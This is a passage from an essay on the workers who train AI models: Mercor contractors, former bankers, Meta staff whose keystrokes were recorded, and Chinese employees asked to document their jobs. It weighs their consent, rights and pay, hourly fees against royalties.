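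These are advertised rates, and the work may not last. Katya, a former journalist who spoke to ifeng.com under a false name, had moved into content marketing but found that AI had automated much of it. An advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more led her to Mercor's site, which asked her to turn on her camera for an interview with an AI. She found this suspicious and closed the page. A few weeks later, still out of work, she was invited to apply to Mercor and did the interview. Weeks after that, she joined a project with several hundred others. She enjoyed the work and had begun saving for a flat, but the project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced its cancellation. At the advertised $45 an hour, two eight-hour days would have earned her $720.

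She accepted Mercor's next offer, which came with an induction on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed. Her alternative was unemployment. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) finds that many people who train AI are in a similar position, including professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Others have full-time jobs and do it for extra money, so they can refuse a bad offer more easily.

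Investors valued Mercor at $10 billion in 2025. *Empresa de etiquetado de datos con IA, Mercor, busca recaudar 500 mdd* (Nieva, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company was seeking $500 million at a valuation of $20 billion, which would give each of its three founders an estimated fortune of $4.3 billion. The $10 billion increase would equal about $333,000 for each person who works through Mercor in a typical week. However, the valuation depends on future profits, and investors could lose their money if AI companies come to need fewer experts. The contributors have already been paid and bear none of that risk.

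### Former bankers and their successors

Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at $150 an hour, to write prompts and build financial models. The aim was to teach its systems the work of junior bankers.

A former banker has already left that job, and L in the bargaining formula includes only what she would lose. It leaves out the salary of a 22-year-old whom a bank might not hire in 2028. That graduate would have reason to ask for much more than $150 an hour, but she doesn't have the skill yet and nobody needs her agreement. The same problem arose with the child actors on *Peppa Pig*, whose voices could be used in place of the next child's.

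### What contributors sign away

Before starting, Katya had to sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. Nobody told her whose model she was training, so she had no way to refuse a particular developer or find out later what her work had earned.

Contributors also normally give up their rights in what they write. In the United States, a freelancer usually owns the copyright in her text unless she signs it away, so a company that buys criteria has good reason to require a full assignment. Keeping the copyright would be worth little to her, because it would protect the wording of her criteria but wouldn't stop anyone from using the underlying method of valuing a company.

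Monitoring can help a company that pays by the hour check that people worked those hours, but it can also expose private information or other clients' work. In October 2026 Scale AI, another large supplier of training data, was accused of spying on the people who train AI for it, according to Euronews' *Why should Big Tech see your tasks?* (2026).

Some contributors sued Scale AI in 2024 and its competitor Surge AI in 2025, arguing that the companies had wrongly treated them as independent contractors, who lack employees' rights to a minimum wage and overtime pay. Winning would help workers whose hours vary from week to week, but it probably wouldn't give them a share in the model, because an American employer automatically owns what its employees write as part of their jobs.

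Former employers may have claims too. In January 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI and Handshake AI, which recruits contractors, had asked people to upload real work from past or current jobs, after removing confidential information. A former banker may use what she learned about valuing a company, but the spreadsheet she built at the bank normally belongs to the bank, so only the bank can license it. She could breach her old contract by uploading it for a fee, even with the client's name removed, because the bank may want to keep the formulas secret.

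### Meta records its own staff

An employer can teach a model how its staff work without hiring anyone new. In April 2026 Meta began installing software on its US employees' computers that recorded mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots, according to *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI* (Roytburg, 2026). Meta said its models were good at coding but bad at ordinary actions, such as choosing from a drop-down menu. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's head of technology, described a future in which AI agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them.

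At first, Meta employees could not refuse to be tracked. Bosworth told staff, "There is no option to opt out of this on your work provided laptop" (The Next Web, *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*). In May, days before mass layoffs, employees called the company an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" in leaflets they left in several offices, and colleagues in Britain were trying to unionise (The Next Web, *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs*, 2026). More than 1,800 people eventually signed a petition to end the programme.

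In June, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for a full exemption. Employees can pause to hide a password or an immigration document, but pausing does little for someone who objects to teaching a model her job, since she would have to stop the recording during her ordinary work.

Meta then suspended the programme after one of its engineers found that people across the company could see the data, including private conversations. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that the programme was still suspended in September and that Meta has said taking part will be optional if it returns. The company hasn't said whether it trained any models on the recordings. The protests won the pauses, but the leak seems to have done more to stop the programme.

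In May, Meta moved roughly 6,500 staff into AI training work, a transfer that employees called "the draft". Six weeks later it told them it would "defer to each individual's choice", according to The State of AI's *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (2026). Meta probably gave way partly because good engineers can find other jobs. A call-centre agent who works for a subcontractor in Manila has much less bargaining power.

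A right to opt out protects an employee's privacy better than it protects her job. If Meta restarts the programme and a few thousand employees decline to take part, data from the rest will still train the model to use drop-down menus.

### Writing down a job in China

Workers at some Chinese companies told MIT Technology Review, as Futurism recounts, that their bosses were making them describe their work in detail so that AI agents could take over particular tasks. Such agents can use "skills", which are packages of instructions, tools and steps that they call up when needed. According to *When workers become 'skills'*, companies can build these packages from employees' documents, emails and activity records.

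Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer, took less than four hours to develop Colleague Skill, a free joke program that imitates a co-worker using their chat history and personal details. It spread widely among young workers worried about their jobs, Jiang reports in the South China Morning Post.

An employee who has to write instructions for an AI agent can hold something back, which is harder when software logs everything she does. Her guide to late deliveries might tell the agent to email the supplier but not mention that she always phones the warehouse manager first, because he knows where the lorry is. Her boss may not notice the omission until the agent fails, but if she leaves out too much, she risks being disciplined for doing the task badly.

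Chinese law may protect workers better against dismissal than against having their skill copied. Pak (2026) reports in *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* that Chinese courts have sided with displaced workers, but employees remain anxious as the government pushes companies to adopt AI in a weak economy. A worker who keeps her job after writing the instructions has lost less than a dismissed worker, but she may find it harder to get a raise or a similar job elsewhere. Caixin Global's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026) reports that experts also want rules on consent and on what happens to a worker's data after she resigns.

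### Whether an employee can say no

Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues interviewed 20 designers, writers and programmers, 12 of them company employees, for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025). Almost all wanted companies to ask before training a model on their work. Those who thought this unnecessary were employees who said their company already owned what they made.

Several employees doubted that they could refuse. A software engineer at a large Canadian company said, "We can't really tell them they can't use our code for training". Kyi and colleagues conclude that workers may have a right to refuse in theory but feel forced to agree because the alternative is unemployment. Very few of their interviewees belonged to a union.

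All 20 wanted payment for training. Many employees thought their salary covered it while they worked for the company, but wanted more if the company kept using their work after they left. This distinction is reasonable because a salary pays for current work, and an employee who thinks it is too low can ask for a raise or leave. After she leaves, the model can keep using her methods, but she has no salary to renegotiate.

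Consent given once can also go out of date. A programmer at a small company was fairly comfortable with training because the tools weren't yet powerful, but said he would be much more reluctant if they could learn enough from his code to threaten his prospects elsewhere. Models have improved greatly since those interviews, so someone who agreed then might refuse now, but the company would already have the code.

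Twenty interviews can't show how common these views are. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and on Fiverr, and the average age was under 29. Older employees with more savings or rare skills might feel freer to refuse.

### Why the price is usually an hourly fee

Experts are paid by the hour partly because many people can do the same work. Suppose a lawyer's five-hour task is worth $5,000 to an AI company. If another lawyer of equal ability will do it for $2,000, then C is $2,000. If the first lawyer could earn $1,500 from clients in that time, L is $1,500, and an even split gives her $1,750, or $350 an hour. A copywriter without other work has an L of zero and competes with thousands of people in the same position. So the gap between $45 and $400 an hour probably depends more on what each could earn elsewhere than on what the model learns from them.

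A royalty would also be hard to calculate. When a customer asks a chatbot to value a bakery, the answer may draw on criteria from a hundred bankers, several textbooks and the ratings of earlier users. A developer could estimate the bankers' contribution as a group by training one model with their work and another without it, but this would not show how much each banker contributed.

A group royalty might not pay the bankers more. A hundred bankers who each work 100 hours at $150 an hour receive $1.5 million in total. A 1 percent royalty would match that only if the developer earned $150 million from their work. The hourly fee is paid even if the product fails, but the developer keeps the gain if it succeeds. The bankers could ask for a smaller fee plus a royalty, but a developer has little reason to agree while others accept the fee alone.

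Employees seldom receive even an hourly fee when their work is used to train a model. The employer already has the records and can argue that wages have paid for them. That argument is weaker if the wage was set before anyone expected the records to be used this way. The call-centre agents, for example, were paid to answer customers, and training the tool on their chats produced a second benefit.

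### Do workers gain anyway?

Employers and AI companies can reply that workers gain in other ways, and the call-centre study gives them some support. New agents learned faster and, when the tool was off, kept part of what they had learned. Customers asked to speak to a manager about a quarter less often. Among agents with less than six months' experience, the share who left fell from 25 percent to about 15 percent, although the company may have given the tool first to people it expected to stay.

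But most of these gains went to agents who had contributed the least to the tool. The study also doesn't show what happened to wages or to the number of jobs. After a 15 percent rise in productivity, the company would need about 15 percent more chats to keep everyone's hours the same. Better service might attract them, since long waits make some customers give up on support. The tool only advised agents, but a company today can let a model answer many customers directly, so a would-be agent may never get the job in which she would have learned.

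Pay for training models is a more direct gain, and a substantial one for some professionals. A lawyer who finds 100 hours of this work at $400 an hour earns $40,000, while a copywriter at $45 an hour earns $4,500. If the models later reduce each one's income by $10,000 a year, the lawyer's fee covers four years of losses and the copywriter's covers less than six months. Both are right to take the work if they can get it, because someone else would probably have trained the models and they would have lost the income anyway.

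The lawyer may also be able to sell her skill more than once, because courts and legislatures keep changing the law and an AI company will want someone to write the criteria for the next civil rights statute. It may need to buy the criteria for a good product description only once.
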